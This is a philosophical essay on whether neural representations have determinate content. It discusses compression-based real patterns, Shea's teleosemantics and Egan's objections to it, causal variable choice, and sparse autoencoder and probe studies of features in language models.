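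An investigator who uses both labels needs no bits for the 800 trials on which they agree, and 200 bits to record what happened on the other 200. If the second label takes fewer than 269 bits to state, this combined description is shorter than one based on F or G alone. But it doesn't break the tie between F and G. It treats the cell's firing on the disputed trials as a coin toss, and it gives no reason to say that the cell was wrong when it departed from F rather than when it departed from G.

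Both patterns are determinately real in Dennett's sense, since each exists in the record with exactly 100 exceptions. But the question of which firings were errors may have no answer. If only compression bears on content, the cell's accuracy is unsettled on the 200 disputed trials and settled on the other 800, as a vague word has clear and borderline cases. Someone who accepts that one vehicle can have several contents could say that on each disputed trial the cell was accurate about one thing and inaccurate about another. A realist could say that only F is the cell's content, because of its history or its effects, and that G is a regularity with no bearing on accuracy. A tie in compression is compatible with all three views, so it cannot by itself establish that nothing in the system privileges one variable set.

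### The choice of language

The length of a description depends on the language it is in. If investigators using different technical languages get different lengths, they may also disagree about which label is best. The problem of choosing variables would then recur as a problem of choosing a vocabulary.

Mathematicians have a partial answer. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of data, K, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. According to the *invariance theorem*, for any two general-purpose programming languages there is a constant *c* such that, for every string S:

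|K₁(S) − K₂(S)| ≤ c

Changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program for a set of data by at most a fixed amount, however long the data are. This is because a programmer can take the shortest program in one language and put in front of it an interpreter for that language, written in the other. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, rely on this result to defend compressibility as an objective measure.

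The theorem doesn't guarantee that *c* is small. A 5,000-bit interpreter makes no practical difference to a recording of several gigabytes. But a record of 1,000 trials takes only 1,000 bits, so the theorem would allow any label to come out best in some language. One could even design a language with a single-symbol command for printing a particular random string. Suñé and Martínez cite an argument by Stephen Petersen that such tricks become negligible if the language has to be simple. That requirement excludes perverse languages, but two reasonable ones could still differ by enough bits to reverse a close result.

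The problem is less serious when one label wins by a wide margin. "Dots moving right" beat "red dots" by 730 bits, and an investigator whose language had no word for motion could probably define one in fewer bits than that. The lead would also grow with more data of the same kind, to about 730,000 bits after a million trials, while the definition would stay the same length. Language matters more when two labels perform equally well on each trial, because more trials will never separate them and the few bits between them may reflect only the choice of language.

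### Too many patterns

Almost any label will fit a recording if we allow enough exceptions. McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, argues that there is no good way to separate real patterns from the rest and concludes that all patterns are real. His chapter appeared in a collection on Dennett's paper. Dennett planned to reply to each chapter but died before he could, according to one of the editors (University of Arizona College of Information Science, *Real Patterns in Science and Nature*, 2026).

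McAllister starts from the fact that any set of numbers is the sum of any pattern we choose and a remainder. Oceanographers use this to find several patterns in a single set of sea-level measurements, including a bulge around the equator caused by the Earth's rotation, broad hills and valleys caused by uneven gravity, and smaller variations caused by tides and currents. Each pattern leaves a different amount of noise, and McAllister thinks any limit on the amount allowed would be arbitrary. He also argues that because the world causes the data as a whole, some part of the world must cause each component, whichever components we choose.

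That last step looks mistaken. Suppose a shopper buys two items for £5 each. We can write her bill of £10 as £7 plus £3, but no item or group of items cost £7. Dennett's test also doesn't need an arbitrary limit on noise, because a pattern fails when stating it and listing its exceptions takes as many bits as the bit map. A random list of 1,000 predictions takes about 1,000 bits to state, so it fails even before we count its exceptions.

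McAllister has a better argument against the compression test. A cause can produce the same pattern in two experiments, but in the second, other causes may add so much variation that a different pattern compresses the data better. The test would then pick out the original pattern only in the first experiment, although its cause was present in both. So the test measures how well a pattern fits particular data, not whether the pattern has a cause. Dennett can accept that, because he says only that a pattern exists in some data. For labels, this means a good fit in one task doesn't guarantee a good fit in another, as with the hippocampal cells that followed pitch only while the rats had a use for it.

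Many labels still pass this test, including "red dots", although the cell seemed to respond only to motion. In a 2007 book, James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to exclude such redundant patterns. They required a real pattern to support predictions about new cases, and they ruled out any pattern that a simpler one made unnecessary. Suñé and Martínez show that this definition lets in too much. In a data set made of two copies of a long random string, the first third of the string is a real pattern because it occurs twice. But if we attach an equally long piece of noise to that third, the result still meets the definition, although the noise describes nothing.

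In their own definition, Suñé and Martínez use K(D|P), the length of the shortest program that outputs the data D when it can also use the pattern P. A pattern Q is dispensable if there is another pattern P such that:

K(D|P,Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q)

A pattern is real if it carries information about some data set and is not dispensable for describing it. A pattern Q is dispensable if it adds nothing to what a simpler pattern P provides. Neither of the labels F and G makes the other dispensable, since an investigator who has one saves bits by adding the other. Having one also doesn't reduce the information lost by ignoring exceptions to the other. The label "red dots" adds nothing once we know which way the dots moved, so it drops out if the record of motion is simpler than the record of colour. If the record of colour were a few bits simpler than the record of motion, "red dots" would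 stay, although it would be no more useful than before. Which record is simpler may depend on the language.

Millhouse proposes a different restriction in *Really Real Patterns* (2022). He requires that a short program be able to produce a faithful interpretation of a physical system as having a given pattern. This would give some reason to prefer numbers to presidents in describing Egan's adding machine, because a program can generate the numbers from 1 to 18 by a simple rule but needs a list to match the machine's states with presidents. But the two programs differ only by the length of that list, and both interpretations describe the same causes and effects.

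### Patterns that the brain does not use

A label can compress an investigator's recordings without showing anything about how the brain uses the signal. In Heemskerk's example, one neuron fires at different rates for green and blue, but later neurons respond the same way to both. The labels "green" and "blue" would compress a record of that neuron's firing perfectly, but they would not shorten a record of what the later neurons did.

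Dennett says that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of the right kind has found a causal power, which they can test by changing one thing and seeing what else changes. A sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and the sign's meaning predicts this better than the colour of its letters. But prediction alone doesn't establish a causal power. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but forcing the needle down doesn't cause one. The support for Dennett's claim about causes comes from the experiment with the sign, in which someone changes the meaning and watches the crowd.

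Ladyman's criticism of Dennett's Game of Life example suggests how to improve the test. He agrees with Dennett that science is about real patterns, but points out that the cells are the only data in the Game of Life, so there is no independent way to detect a glider. Scientists usually expect a real thing to show up in several kinds of data. The last doubters accepted atoms after very different methods gave matching estimates of how many there were. Similarly, an investigator could test whether the label "dots moving right" predicts when a neuron fires, how later neurons respond, what the monkey chooses, and what happens when she stimulates the neuron. The label "red dots" might predict only when the neuron fires.

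In an essay on Dennett's paper, John Haugeland argued that recognising a pattern means nothing unless some standard can show the recognition to be wrong. He looked for that standard in the larger pattern to which the recognised thing belongs. In chess, for example, a piece is a rook because of its role in the game, whatever its shape. A cell's role in an animal's behaviour might supply a similar standard, under which regular errors would still count as errors, as they do not under compression alone.

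Which label is favoured depends on which data are included. If an investigator records only the frog's cell, its tongue and whatever is moving, she can use "small dark moving thing" and doesn't need "fly". If she also records whether the frog gets nourishment, she needs to distinguish flies from pellets. Suñé and Martínez say that the data must come from genuine empirical research, but both records could meet that requirement. She can use compression to rank the labels once she has chosen a record, but not to decide whether the frog's nourishment belongs in it.

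## Realist accounts of what fixes content

Realists about content think that the frog's nourishment helps fix what the frog represents, whether or not an investigator takes it into account. The frog's eye controls its tongue as it does partly because snapping at flies fed its ancestors. On this view, an experimenter chooses which question to ask about a cell, such as whether it represents food, but facts about the animal make her answer right or wrong.

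Realists can therefore accept the first premise of the argument for indeterminacy, that labels vary with the investigator's variables, but they reject the second, that nothing in the system privileges one set of variables. Some don't think they have to explain what makes one set privileged. Coelho Mollo calls them primitivists and cites as an example Tyler Burge, who treats representation as a basic posit of a successful science, much as physicists treat fundamental entities. Others, whom he calls robust realists, expect to explain content without presupposing it. They look at why a behaviour has persisted, how later stages of processing use a signal, and what changes when someone intervenes. Nicholas Shea's theory draws on all three.

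### A robot and its charger

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) introduces the theory with a simple robot that moves along a line. One component tracks the robot's position, and another holds the position of a charging point. The robot subtracts the first from the second and uses the result to drive its wheels. If the charger is at 10 and the robot is at 4, the result is 6 and the robot moves forward. At 10 the result is zero and it stops. If someone pushes it past the charger to 13, the result is −3 and it comes back.

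Reaching the charger is what Shea calls a *task function*, an outcome that some process has stabilised and that the system produces robustly, from a range of starting points and despite disturbances. Natural selection and learning from feedback can both stabilise an outcome. An outcome can also stabilise itself by keeping the system going, as recharging does for the robot. A designer's intentions can give an artefact a task function too, but Shea sets these cases aside because intentions already have content.

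The history distinguishes success from failure. Suppose an earthquake in a workshop assembles an exact copy of the robot, which happens to stop at 10. A jolt then changes one of its components, and it begins to stop at 7. So far, nothing makes this a mistake rather than a new habit. But if there is a charger at 10, and the copy had recharged there several times before the jolt, stopping at 10 is part of the reason it still runs. Stopping at 7 is then a failure, which an inaccurate representation inside the robot can explain.

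Shea accepts that the copy represents nothing when it first exists, although it is physically identical to a robot that represents its position. Some people will find this hard to believe, but theories that rely on evolution alone have the more extreme consequence that the copy would never represent anything, however much it learned. Even so, Shea's view means that recordings from a brain cannot by themselves establish what a cell represents, because two identical brains could have different histories.

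### Location, dot or view

Shea, in his replies to reviews of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, applies the theory to a rat in a maze. At location L, the rat sees where some food is, its brain works out a route, and it sets off in an efficient direction. Shea supposes that the rat had set off from L before and found food, so that the reward reinforced both the computation and the behaviour. One of its place cells was firing at the time, and the firing correlated with three conditions:

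- the rat is at L;
- the rat is at a place with a little black dot on the floor;
- the rat is at a place from which certain features of the maze appear at certain angles to each other.

An investigator could label the cell "location", "dot" or "view", and each label might predict its firing well. But the rat's direction of travel led to food because the rat was at L. The dot did not contribute. One could still cite the dot to explain why the rat found food, but only by adding that places with a dot tend to be L. Shea calls an explanation that needs such an extra link *mediated*. On his theory, a cell represents a condition if the cell's correlation with that condition has an *unmediated* role in explaining how the system's internal processing enables it to perform its task functions. The place cell therefore represents location.

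He compares the case with weighing scales. Larger everyday objects tend to be heavier, so volume correlates with which way the scales tip, but mass causes them to tip. "Whether a condition is a cause is not observer relative," he writes. By his own standard, weight may be a better answer than mass, since an object's mass tips the scales only through gravity's pull on it. But that would also be a fact about the scales, and volume would still be the wrong answer.

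The book offers a practical but fallible way to look for the right correlation, which is to find the one that would most help the system succeed if it were stronger and do the most harm if it were weaker. Suppose the place cell is right about the rat's location on 95 runs out of 100, and the rat finds food on those 95. If the cell tracked location perfectly, the rat would succeed on all 100. Now suppose the dot is at L on only 97 runs, because an assistant sometimes redraws it elsewhere. A cell that tracked the dot perfectly would lead the rat to food on only those 97. "Location" is therefore a better candidate for the cell's content than "dot", whichever the investigator thought of first.

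Shea's rat is a simplified example, so he can stipulate its history. With real animals, experimenters have to find out what the cells do, and the cells may not track location. In the mice described earlier, hippocampal firing seemed to track the animals' plans for action.

### Praise and number

The theory also helps with the neuron that responds to written and spoken praise. Shea discusses a similar case involving number. People and other animals can judge roughly how many objects, tones or flashes they just perceived, and there is evidence that part of the parietal cortex records all these numbers in a common form. One investigator might say that the activity represents the number of tones on some occasions and the number of flashes on others, while another might say that it always represents number.

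Shea favours number as the content, because people can compare quantities across the senses, for instance by judging whether they heard more tones than they saw dots. The brain can do this because it uses one signal in the same way whatever the source, while a separate signal indicates what kind of thing was counted. Similarly, the praise neuron represents praise if later stages of the brain respond to it in the same way whether the person read or heard the praise, and if responding this way has helped the person deal with other people.

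### What the toad needs and what it responds to

Millikan and Neander also appeal to functions, as Shea does, but they disagree with each other about high and low contents because they start from different parts of the system. Millikan starts with the *consumer* of a signal, the part of the system that uses it. To find the content, she asks how the consumer's responses led to survival and reproduction in the past, and what had to be true of the world for them to do so. For a toad's snapping, the answer is that there is food where it snaps.

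Neander starts with what a mechanism has the function of responding to. *Content is pragmatic* (Egan, 2020) describes Neander's account of T5-2 cells, which help a toad catch prey. These cells respond to moving, wormlike things, edible or not, and don't respond to food that looks different. Neander concludes that they represent a moving wormlike stimulus at a particular location.

If an experimenter drags a thin strip of cardboard past the toad, the cells fire. They misrepresent the cardboard on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's. Shea replies to Neander that a mechanism working perfectly can still misrepresent when the environment is unlike the one that stabilised it. He also argues that contents like Neander's explain failure badly. Toads that move to a place full of inedible wormlike things will go hungry, even though on her theory all their representations may have been accurate.

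The theories differ even more over the kimus, creatures imagined by the philosopher Paul Pietroski. The red colour of the sun attracts kimus, so they climb hills at dusk and escape the snorfs, which hunt only in the valleys. The surviving kimus may never have met a snorf. Pietroski thinks they must represent redness, as a theory like Neander's would imply. Shea says that if kimus are as simple as the story suggests, they represent the direction free of snorfs. He gives little weight to intuitions about such cases, which probably draw on our own experience of seeing red.

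He departs from Millikan by giving the consumer no special role. In the visual system, signals branch, rejoin and loop back, so a signal may have no single consumer. A signal can also have two uses, with a different content for each. In the worm *C. elegans*, pressure at the front triggers a reflex that would interfere when the worm pushes itself forward. The motor signal for moving forward also cancels this reflex. Roughly, its content is "move forward" for the muscles and "the worm is moving itself forward" for the reflex. Which content applies depends on the part of the worm that uses the signal, whether or not anyone is studying the worm.

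The dispute between Neander and her critics is harder for a realist to dismiss. Shea says that the contents Neander assigns are suited to explaining how a toad picks out prey, whereas his own are suited to explaining why its behaviour succeeds or fails. The cells really do both respond to wormlike shapes and help the toad eat. If "content" can refer to either relation, whether the toad is mistaken about the cardboard depends on which question we are asking, as Egan would expect.

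### Egan's objection to unmediated causes

Egan thinks that Shea's theory relies on a theorist's interests even when rival theories are set aside. She accepts that the correlations he appeals to are objective, but says that there are too many of them. The frog's cell fires in response to flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects. Shea prefers the last of these because it gives an unmediated explanation of how the frog gets fed. He had written that without the extra link between small dark things and food, it would be "opaque" how responding to small dark things helped frogs. Egan replies that simplicity and transparency are qualities theorists like in an explanation. She writes that the distinction between mediated and unmediated explanations "does not pick out a difference in the world".

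Shea answers that the distinction concerns what stabilised the behaviour, not what makes the cell fire. Frogs survived because they ate flies, not because what they ate was black. The unmediated explanation is easier to follow because it mentions only the causes, but that ease doesn't determine the content. He compares this to the length of a text. A longer text is usually harder to explain, but its length depends on how many words it contains, not on how hard anyone finds it.

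This is a good answer to the objection as Egan puts it. Her three statements are all about what makes the cell fire, whereas he is asking about what happened next. A frog that caught a white fly would have been fed and one that caught a black pellet would not, regardless of which explanation anyone prefers.

However, Egan also notes that the correlation with nutritious objects counts as unmediated only once the task function has been specified as getting nutrients. Shea thinks the behaviour's history specifies the function, but that history is a chain of causes. He says that when a macaque picks up a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help to stabilise the behaviour, but only getting the grape does so directly. By the same reasoning, absorbing the sugar does so even more directly. Shea can still identify the function as getting the grape by requiring that the animal produce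 the outcome robustly and that signals in its brain correlate with the relevant conditions. These requirements may be enough, but he chose them because he wanted contents that explain success and failure.

The same problem arises in one of Shea's own examples, a small artificial network that has learned to sort objects into two boxes by category. Its input units respond to features such as size, its output units respond to the category, and each unit in between responds to one particular object. If a middle unit confuses two objects of the same category, both still go into the right box. Improving the unit's correlation with its object would help no more than improving its correlation with the category, so Shea's practical test does not decide between them. He says the unit represents the particular object because this gives a better understanding of how the network does the task. Egan could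 fairly call better understanding an interest. But the network's wiring supports the same answer, because different objects activate different middle units, and a description that gave all the units for one category the same content would leave this out.

In a later reply to the philosopher Robert Rupert, Shea says that which behaviours can count as successes is "a question for the theorist". He proposes that in many central cases successes are behaviours that fulfil task functions, because task functions belong to a group of features that occur together in nature. Shea thus concedes theorists a say in what the theory of content is, but not in what a particular cell represents. Similarly, zoologists who have decided what "predator" means can't then decide whether owls are predators. On Egan's view, by contrast, two theorists with different aims can correctly assign different contents to the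 same cell in a frog.

Egan also objects, in line with her general view, that Shea's causal facts explain the frog's behaviour without mentioning content. Shea replies that correlations may explain how an animal produces an outcome but not why that outcome is a success. He thinks explaining the success also requires the history of stabilisation, and that content consists in the correlations and this history together. Egan could include the history in her theory proper and still decline to call it content. She and Shea would then agree about nearly all the facts, but not about whether those facts determine a single content before a theorist chooses a gloss.

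### Whether causes depend on the variables

Shea assumes that causal facts are objective. If they turn out to depend on our interests, he says, so do the findings of every other science, and content is no less objective than those findings. But the argument about labels could also apply to causal facts, because scientists have to choose which variables to use when they describe causes.

Woodward (2016), in *The problem of variable choice*, observes that researchers who use different variables often reach different conclusions about which causal relationships a system contains. For example, suppose an assistant puts X drops of juice in a rat's left cup and Y drops in its right cup, choosing the two amounts independently. A researcher who records X and Y finds no correlation between them. A colleague records the total, U = X + Y, and the difference, V = X − Y. As with the sounds at the two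 ears, U and V are correlated if X varies more widely than Y, so she might conclude that the total affects the difference, or that something else affects both.

*Green and grue causal variables* discusses a result by Peter Spirtes, who showed that two different sets of variables can give equivalent descriptions of one causal system, which suggests that neither set is the correct one. The title refers to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. "Grue" looks artificial to people who start with "green" and "blue", but someone who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green". Similarly, U is a compound of X and Y, but X can also be defined as half the sum of U and V.

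Woodward nevertheless assumes that some variables are better than others for analysing causes, and defends criteria for choosing them. On his *interventionist* account, roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first while holding other factors fixed would change the second. Interventions can break the symmetry between the two lists. If each cup has its own tap, turning one tap changes X but not Y, and it changes both U and V. If instead one tap fills both cups equally and a pump moves juice between them, the tap changes only U and the pump changes only V. Researchers can find out which apparatus they have by operating the controls.

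Some variables are poor candidates for causes because changing them is ambiguous. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses an example from Spirtes and Richard Scheines about total cholesterol. Its components can affect the heart differently, so raising the total could do harm or good, depending on which component rises. The same problem applies to labels for the earlier pair of neurons, where n₁ fires at half the total of X and Y, and n₂ at half the difference. If the assistant adds two drops of juice, n₁ rises by 1 wherever he puts them. But n₂ rises by 1 if both go in the left cup, falls by 1 if both go in the right, and doesn't change if one goes in each. The total is therefore a well-defined cause of n₁'s firing but not of n₂'s.

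An explanation should also specify the cause at the right level of detail. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that pecks at anything red. If it pecks at something scarlet, the better explanation is that the thing is red, because any other shade of red would have had the same effect. Likewise, if there are four drops in the left cup and two in the right, n₁ fires at 3 because the total is six, and three drops in each cup would have had the same effect.

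So causal facts favour certain variables, but only once we have said which physical quantity we want to explain. The best variable is U for n₁, V for n₂, X for the sum of the two rates, and Y for the difference between them. Choosing between the list containing U and V and the list containing X and Y requires deciding whether the vehicles are the single neurons or the sum and difference of their rates.

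Scientists often choose variables for more practical reasons. *A model based approach to the problem of variable choice* argues that they should justify their choices by the limits of their measurements, data and modelling techniques. That may be sound advice, and it helps explain why laboratories use different lists of variables, but it doesn't follow that those lists match the brain equally well.

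### Two rats with the same neurons

The cup example can also show what evidence would favour one list over the other. Two hypothetical rats, Ada and Ben, each have a pair of neurons that fire at the rates above, so recordings from the two pairs look identical.

In Ada's brain, n₁ alone affects whether she leaves her nest, and n₂ alone affects which cup she goes to first. She has learned to leave only when there is enough juice to be worth the trip, and to go to the fuller cup before other rats arrive. These habits have persisted because of the total amount of juice and the difference between the cups. According to Shea's theory, n₁ represents the total and n₂ the difference, so (U, V) is the right list.

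Ben has learned to press a left-hand lever once for each drop in the left cup and a right-hand lever once for each drop in the right cup. He gets a separate reward for each lever. One group of cells in his brain adds the two rates, n₁ and n₂, to control his left paw, and another subtracts n₂ from n₁ to control his right paw. The vehicles are the sum and the difference of the rates. They represent the amounts in the two cups, and (X, Y) is the correct list.

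An experimenter could tell Ada from Ben by stimulating the neurons. With four drops on the left and two on the right, n₁ fires at 3 and n₂ at 1.

| Stimulation | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Raise n₂ by 1 | Prefers the left cup more strongly, but is no more ready to leave her nest | Presses the left lever five times and the right lever once |
| Raise both rates by ½ | Is more ready to leave, and prefers the left cup more strongly | Presses the left lever five times and the right lever twice |

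Raising n₂ alone affects one of Ada's decisions but makes Ben wrong about both levers. Raising both rates makes Ben wrong about only one. The results will be the same whichever list the experimenter started with. Heemskerk's requirement that later stages be able to decode a signal would distinguish the two rats in a similar way. The experimenter would also need to know what the rats had learned, since on Shea's theory the wiring matters only because of what it has enabled them to do.

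In other animals, evidence of this kind would not favour either list. Suppose a third rat has a separate later cell for every combination of amounts, such as four drops on the left and two on the right, or three on each side, and has learned a different response to each combination. No later cell uses U, V, X or Y by itself. But "four on the left and two on the right" and "six in total, with two more on the left" are accurate under the same conditions, so both lists give the pair of neurons the same content. A wrong combination may count as one error on one list and two on the other, but the rat's behaviour is the same either way.

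A brain could also use the neurons in both Ada's way and Ben's, and then U, V, X and Y would all be contents, but of different vehicles. If no later stage used the rates, nothing on either list would be a content, however well the list predicted the firing. In a real brain, the experimenter's evidence may underdetermine which of these cases holds, because she can't record from all the later cells or reconstruct what the animal learned.

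### The indeterminacy that realists accept

Shea expects some indeterminacy even given all the causal facts. His theory rules out "small dark moving thing" as the content of the frog's cell, but he thinks it doesn't decide between "fly" and "flying nutritious object". It also doesn't settle whether "fly" means only the insect order Diptera or includes other flying invertebrates. The robot's stored position could equally represent the location of a charging point or of a place worth reaching. In the monkeys that judged colour and motion, the colour signal could represent that most of the dots are red or that the colour in the middle of the screen is mostly red.

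The contents in each pair are not equivalent. A few large red dots among many small green ones could make the screen mostly red while most of the dots were green. There might then be no answer to whether the colour signal was accurate.

Shea calls such indeterminacy "unobjectionable". Nothing in the robot's history has depended on the difference between a charging point and a place worth reaching, because for the robot they have always been the same place. He also thinks words are more precise than the states they describe. English distinguishes "fly" from "flying nutritious object", but we have no reason to expect a simple mechanism in a frog to do so. He leaves open whether the frog's cell has several closely related contents or a single one that English can express only roughly. In the second case, the content isn't strictly indeterminate.

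He expects less indeterminacy in more complex systems, because the contents of their parts have to fit together. The monkeys' brains also carry a signal for the cue. This signal could mean that the reward depends on the colour of most of the dots or on the predominant colour of the screen. If the colour signal is about the dots, the cue signal must be too, or together they would not explain why the monkeys choose correctly. So the theory allows two interpretations of the pair of signals rather than four.

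This indeterminacy doesn't come from an experimenter's choice of variables. It would exist even if nobody had ever studied a frog or a monkey, and a theorist can't remove it by deciding that she is more interested in flies than in food. The larger distinctions still hold, such as the ones between a location and a dot on the floor, or between Ada's contents and Ben's.

The content of the frog's representation may be even less indeterminate than Shea allows. Suppose some frogs reach an island where the flying insects are mostly beetles, which feed them well. If their cells represent flies, the frogs thrive by misrepresenting beetles as flies. If the cells represent flying nutritious objects, their accuracy helps to explain why the frogs thrive. Since Shea wants accuracy to explain success, he has a reason to prefer the second content. Yablo's pigeon example suggests the same answer, because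 beetles would have nourished the frogs' ancestors just as flies did. Shea could reply that the ancestors in fact ate flies, and that we can explain their survival by either the flies or the nourishment.

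## What network features add to the argument

An experimenter trying to find out what a frog's cell represents can record only some of the later cells, can't stimulate precisely, and has to guess at the animal's history. Researchers who study artificial networks have fewer of these problems. They can record every activation, change any one of them and rerun the same input, and developers can keep a full record of the training. If a network's contents are still unsettled despite all this information, lack of access isn't the reason.

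### Two senses of "feature"

In network research, "feature" can mean either a vehicle, such as a direction in activation space, or a content, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams and colleagues point out that finding a network's vehicles and its contents are separate lines of research.

A researcher can therefore know a representation's content without knowing its vehicle, or the reverse. She may be sure that a network represents which language a text is in but not know which direction carries the information. Or she may find a direction that strongly affects the output but not know what it represents. The claim that a network has no unique set of features is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that the network's activity can be divided into vehicles in several ways, or that no fact determines which properties the network represents.

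### How a sparse autoencoder works

To find directions, researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that they train on the activations of a larger one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe how it works. It first converts the larger network's activations, x, into a list of numbers, f₁ to fₘ, most of which are zero and none negative. Each number gives the strength of one direction. It then adds up the directions in those strengths to rebuild the activations:

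x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b

Here d₁ to dₘ are the directions, which together make up the *dictionary*, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the dictionary to minimise:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second is a penalty for using many directions at once, and the researcher chooses its weight, λ. Some versions have no penalty and keep only the k largest strengths. Afterwards, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate each direction and writes a label for it.

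Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to show how the penalty can affect the result. Suppose a network processes pictures of circles, squares and triangles in red, green or blue, and its activations for a blue square are the sum of a "blue" direction and a "square" direction. A dictionary with six directions, one for each colour and shape, can rebuild the activations using two directions at a time. A dictionary with nine directions, one for each combination, needs only one at a time. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, but the penalty favours the nine-direction dictionary because it uses fewer directions for each picture.

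### Different dictionaries for the same network

Leask and colleagues compared ten autoencoders to see how much dictionary size matters. Eight were trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and their dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 directions. The other two were trained on a newer model, Gemma 2.

Researchers moved directions from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If adding a direction made the smaller dictionary more accurate, the smaller one had been missing information. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 directions had one for the phrase "make sure", while the dictionary with 768 had nothing similar. Other directions in the larger dictionaries represented information the smaller ones already contained, often in finer detail.

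They also trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one large dictionary, to see whether those directions had parts. It rebuilt each one from about four of its own 2,304 directions on average. A direction labelled "Albert Einstein" was rebuilt from directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The researchers then gave a language model the labels of the parts and asked which of five directions they belonged to. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation among the original directions, so many of those directions may contain something the parts leave out.

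Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size "subjective" and recommend trying several sizes for a given task. They studied only two language models and did not test very large dictionaries.

An autoencoder's size is one choice among several. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders of size 16,384 on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and varying only the random starting values. They counted two directions as the same if the cosine of the angle between them was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. They called a direction stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

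The result depended on the kind of autoencoder. In the table below, "vanilla" autoencoders penalise the total strength of the directions, "TopK" ones keep a fixed number of the strongest, and "JumpReLU" ones learn a separate threshold for each direction.

| Autoencoder | Directions active at once | Variance explained | Stable directions | Unstable directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
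| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

A researcher who wants directions that reappear can choose a vanilla autoencoder, but it rebuilds the activations less accurately. Some of the instability comes from the method, since the JumpReLU autoencoder matched the accuracy of the last TopK autoencoder with about a third as many unstable directions. Longer training also reduced the instability, although about 8 per cent of directions in the main TopK setting remained unstable after ten billion tokens.

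Removing the unstable directions damaged the network's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable directions also more often had labels that described word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

The unstable directions rarely reappeared individually across runs, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space each time. A clock face shows how this can happen. We can reach any point on the face by combining arrows from the centre to 12, 4 and 8 in the right strengths, or by combining arrows to 2, 6 and 10. Each arrow in one set is at least 60 degrees from every arrow in the other, which gives a cosine of 0.5 or less. By the researchers' test, no arrow has reappeared, even though both sets cover the same face.

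Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data. They built activations from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, and 20 of those directions lay in a single plane. Their autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the directions they found in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The researchers note that this shows how instability can arise but does not prove that every unstable direction in a language model arises that way.

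### Vehicles, labels and contents

These experiments could support three conclusions of very different strength: that a network's vehicles are not unique, that its labels are not unique, and that its contents are indeterminate.

The evidence about vehicles is mixed. Researchers can describe the same activations using different dictionaries, but the network's later layers receive the activations, not a dictionary. A method that returns a different answer each time may be bad at finding something that is really there. But about half the directions in the main experiment reappeared almost every time. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable directions disappeared, so stability seems to reflect something the network learned.

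Where individual directions are unstable, the vehicle may be the network's position in the whole region. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the reproducible regions as a sign that an explanation can be stable at one level and unstable at the level below. Williams and colleagues go further and question whether a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which are the body's real parts. Similarly, a researcher who wants to control a network's output may need different parts from one who wants to understand how it generalises. This pluralism is compatible with realism about vehicles, since a body really does have both organs and cells.

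Labels are the least secure of the three. Even for the random GPT-2, a language model could write labels that predicted well when the directions would be active, so a label can fit a direction that the network never learned and that another run of the autoencoder wouldn't find. Mace's worry about coarse-graining in the brain has a close parallel here, because a researcher who set the cosine threshold above 0.7 would count fewer directions as stable.

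Suppose a network sees a blue triangle but its activations are those for a blue square. The network has made one error under the dictionary with nine directions, but it is right about the colour and wrong about the shape under the dictionary with six. Both dictionaries give the same conditions for the whole state to be accurate, and they differ only in whether part of it is correct. A researcher can investigate this difference by checking whether later layers use colour separately from shape.

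By contrast, suppose the direction labelled "Einstein" is also active when a text is about Max Planck. That activity is an error if the content is "Einstein" but not if it is "German physicist". This is the disjunction problem, and it would arise even if every autoencoder found the same direction.

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that similarities between networks can't tell us what the networks' states represent or when those states are in error. They are responding to the claim that large networks are converging on the same representation of reality, which is based on evidence that different networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Landau and Keren reply that this evidence shows only that the networks' states vary together. If two networks both confused Planck with Einstein, they would agree perfectly. Landau and Keren also cite a follow-up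 study in which much of the reported agreement disappeared after a correction for chance correlations, which become more numerous as networks grow.

### Information that a network carries and information it uses

A researcher can test for a property directly by training a *probe*, a separate classifier that predicts the property from a network's activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a probe for Othello-GPT, a network trained on the board game Othello. The probe predicts the state of a particular square. If representing something is just carrying information about it, a successful probe is good evidence that the network represents the property.

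However, a network can carry information that it doesn't use, just as later neurons in Heemskerk's example didn't respond to the difference between green and blue. Hu and colleagues cite one study in which networks encoded linguistic properties that their task didn't require, and another in which a probe's accuracy didn't reliably indicate how much the network's behaviour depended on the property. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that work with probes between 2016 and 2019 catalogued many kinds of information in activations, but that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from its presence.

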